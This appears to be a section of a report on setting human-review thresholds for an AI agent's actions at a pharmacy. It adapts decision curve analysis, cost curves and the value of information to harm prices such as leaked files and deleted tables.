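A deployer that cannot settle on a price can compare policies across a range of prices. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for doing this in medicine, decision curve analysis, in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it with the example of a biopsy for prostate cancer. A doctor who would do a biopsy only when the risk of serious cancer is above 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 10% are 1 to 9.

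The method gives each policy a score called net benefit:

net benefit = share of patients correctly sent for biopsy − share sent unnecessarily × odds at the threshold.

In the example, 10% of patients have serious cancer. One test detects 40% of these cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other patients. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9, or 0.03. That is as good as finding three cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 × 1/9, or zero. Repeating the calculation for other thresholds shows that the test has a higher net benefit than doing a biopsy on everyone or on no one at thresholds between about 7% and 31%.

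A decision curve plots these scores against the threshold. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. A policy with the highest curve over the whole plausible range is the best choice even if people disagree about the exact threshold.

For an approval gate, the equivalent is the number of harms stopped minus c / L times the number of reviews. Multiplying by L gives the daily saving in dollars. Suppose 50 of the pharmacy's 250 daily exports go to an address that is not on the customer's account, and these account for 0.4 of the 0.5 leaks a day. Reviewers catch half the harmful exports. Checking the 50 stops 0.2 leaks a day and costs $200, while checking all 250 stops 0.25 and costs $1,000.

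| Price of a leaked file | Check no exports | Check exports to new addresses | Check all exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0 | −$140 | −$925 |
| $1,500 | $0 | $100 | −$625 |
| $8,500 | $0 | $1,500 | $1,125 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $3,800 | $4,000 |

Checking the 50 exports to new addresses is the best policy at any price between $1,000 and $16,000. A manager who favours $1,500 and one who favours $8,500 can therefore agree on the policy without settling on a price. Only someone who puts the price outside that range has a reason to object.

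*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) emphasises that the method works directly on a dataset, without the outside data on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis needs. This suits a deployer with good logs and no price list. The deployer still has to choose a plausible range of prices, and if that range is very wide, several policies may each be best somewhere within it.

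When two curves cross within the range, neither policy is always better. For this case, Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, propose weighting the thresholds and then comparing the areas under the curves. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, adds up net benefit over thresholds from 5% to 50% without weights. In half of that range, a missed case counts as less than 2.7 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, although the ratio reaches 19 at the 5% threshold. An unweighted area would likewise give the pharmacy's lowest harm prices too much influence.

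Cost curves are a related method for when the frequency of harm is also unknown. *Elaboration on Two Points* describes plotting expected cost against a single quantity that combines the costs of errors and the frequency of each class, so that each classifier is a straight line. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that cost curves were developed for classifiers in general, while decision curves come from clinical prediction. A pharmacy with a new agent and no record of its errors may find cost curves more useful at first.

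Both methods can also reveal bad probability estimates. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. For an approval gate, dividing every risk by ten has the same effect on decisions as dividing every harm price by ten. *Decision curve analysis* compares two real prostate cancer models. The one that ranked patients better had less accurate probabilities, so the ranking alone could not show which to use.

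The pharmacy should compare predicted and actual harm separately for each type of action before it spends money on better prices, because predictions can be accurate on average but far off for particular types of action. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 points too high.

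### What a better price is worth

If a price is uncertain and the pharmacy has to choose a policy now, it should use the average of the plausible prices, weighted by probability. The expected loss is proportional to the price, so the best policy at the average price also has the lowest expected cost.

If $200, $2,000 and $20,000 are equally likely to be the true price, the average is $7,400, which leads to 185 reviews a day under the smooth distribution used earlier. Using this average costs about $550 a day more, on average, than knowing the true price would. Using the middle figure of $2,000 would cost about $980 a day more.

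This is consistent with the earlier result that overpricing was the worse mistake for the same distribution, because that result assumed a true price of $2,000. When the true price is unknown, the pharmacy also has to consider that it may be high. Using $2,000 costs an extra $2,800 a day if the true price is $20,000, but only about $130 a day if it is $200.

The $550 is the most that better information about the price could be worth per day. Decision analysts call this limit the expected value of perfect information. It comes to about $200,000 a year, so a serious study of the harm could easily pay for itself, even though it would be worth less than the limit because some uncertainty would remain.

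The same calculation for leaked files gives a much smaller figure. Suppose the pharmacy assigns a 25% probability to a price of $300, 50% to $1,500, and 25% to $8,500. The average is $2,950, so it should check the 50 exports to new addresses, which saves an expected $390 a day. Knowing the true price would change the policy only if that price were $300, when dropping the checks would save $140 a day. That knowledge is therefore worth 25% of $140, or $35 a day, about $12,800 a year. A $50,000 survey of customers would take almost four years to recover its cost, even if it removed all doubt.

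### Deciding which prices to refine

The pharmacy can start by comparing each harm's price range with the break-even price for the actions that could cause that harm. The price ranges in the table come from earlier sections, and the probabilities are assumed. Unless a row lists different values, a review costs $4 and catches half of harmful actions.

| Harm | Chance per action | Price range | Break-even price | Review? |
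|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of all 200,000 records | 0.1% | $3.1 million–$123 million | $8,000 | Always |
| Duplicate $50 refund | 1% | $10–$60 | $800 | Never |
| Leaked file, known address | 0.05% | $300–$8,500 | $16,000 | Never |
| Leaked file, new address | 0.8% | $300–$8,500 | $1,000 | Depends on price |
| Deleted order table ($7 review) | 0.2% | $325–$64,000 | $7,000 | Depends on price |
| Death from an order change ($8.50 review, 80% caught) | 1 in 1 million | $8 million–$20 million | $10.6 million | Depends on price |

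The first three rows need no further work on prices, although the first has a range of $120 million. The other three need different kinds of evidence.

For a file sent to a new address, the pharmacy only has to find out whether the average leak costs more than $1,000. Staff could check by adding up the hours they spent on the last ten leaks, and doing so would cost far less than $12,800.

The $325 price for deleting the order table applies only if the software hides deleted tables for 30 days so that staff can restore them quickly. Without that feature, even a deletion with a working backup costs $7,050, slightly above the break-even price. The pharmacy can mostly settle which price applies by checking whether the feature is switched on.

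More research on the price of a death is unlikely to help soon, because government values have differed for years. Research on the probability would be more useful. If the risk is 2 in 1 million, the break-even price falls to $5.3 million, which is below every value in the range, so the pharmacist should review the change whichever value the pharmacy prefers.

When an action has several possible harms, testing prices one at a time can miss a change in the review decision. For the account merge in the first section, a $4 review prevents $1.50 in disrupted orders, $1.50 in leaked records and $2 in injuries. Lowering any one of the three prices by 25% leaves the total above $4, but lowering all three by 25% reduces it to $3.75, and the merge no longer needs a review. The pharmacy should therefore run its logged actions through the rule twice, once with every price at the bottom of its range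 and once with every price at the top. If an action gets the same decision both times, no combination of prices within the ranges will change it. The pharmacy should repeat the test with lower and higher catch rates, since an error in the catch rate affects the estimates for every harm at once.

The ranges themselves may be too narrow. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams of people and AI agents, bases some of its inputs on data, such as agents asking for help 1–3% of the time. It then adds a pessimistic case not based on data, with the weakest agents and ten times the highest cost, to test whether its conclusions about using many agents still hold. The pharmacy can likewise multiply its highest prices by ten. Leaks to known addresses would then cost $85,000 each, above the $16,000 break-even price, so the decision not to check those exports depends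 on the range being roughly right. Duplicate refunds would cost $600 each, still below their break-even price of $800, so the decision about refunds is safer. Neither test is enough for very rare, very large losses, which make averages unreliable.

The pharmacy should publish the low, central and high price for each harm, and the number of daily reviews each price implies. For leaked files, the entry would list prices of $300, $1,500 and $8,500, which imply reviewing 0, 50 and 50 exports a day. A reader who disagrees with the $1,500 can then see that a different price would change the number of reviews only if it were below $1,000 or above $16,000.
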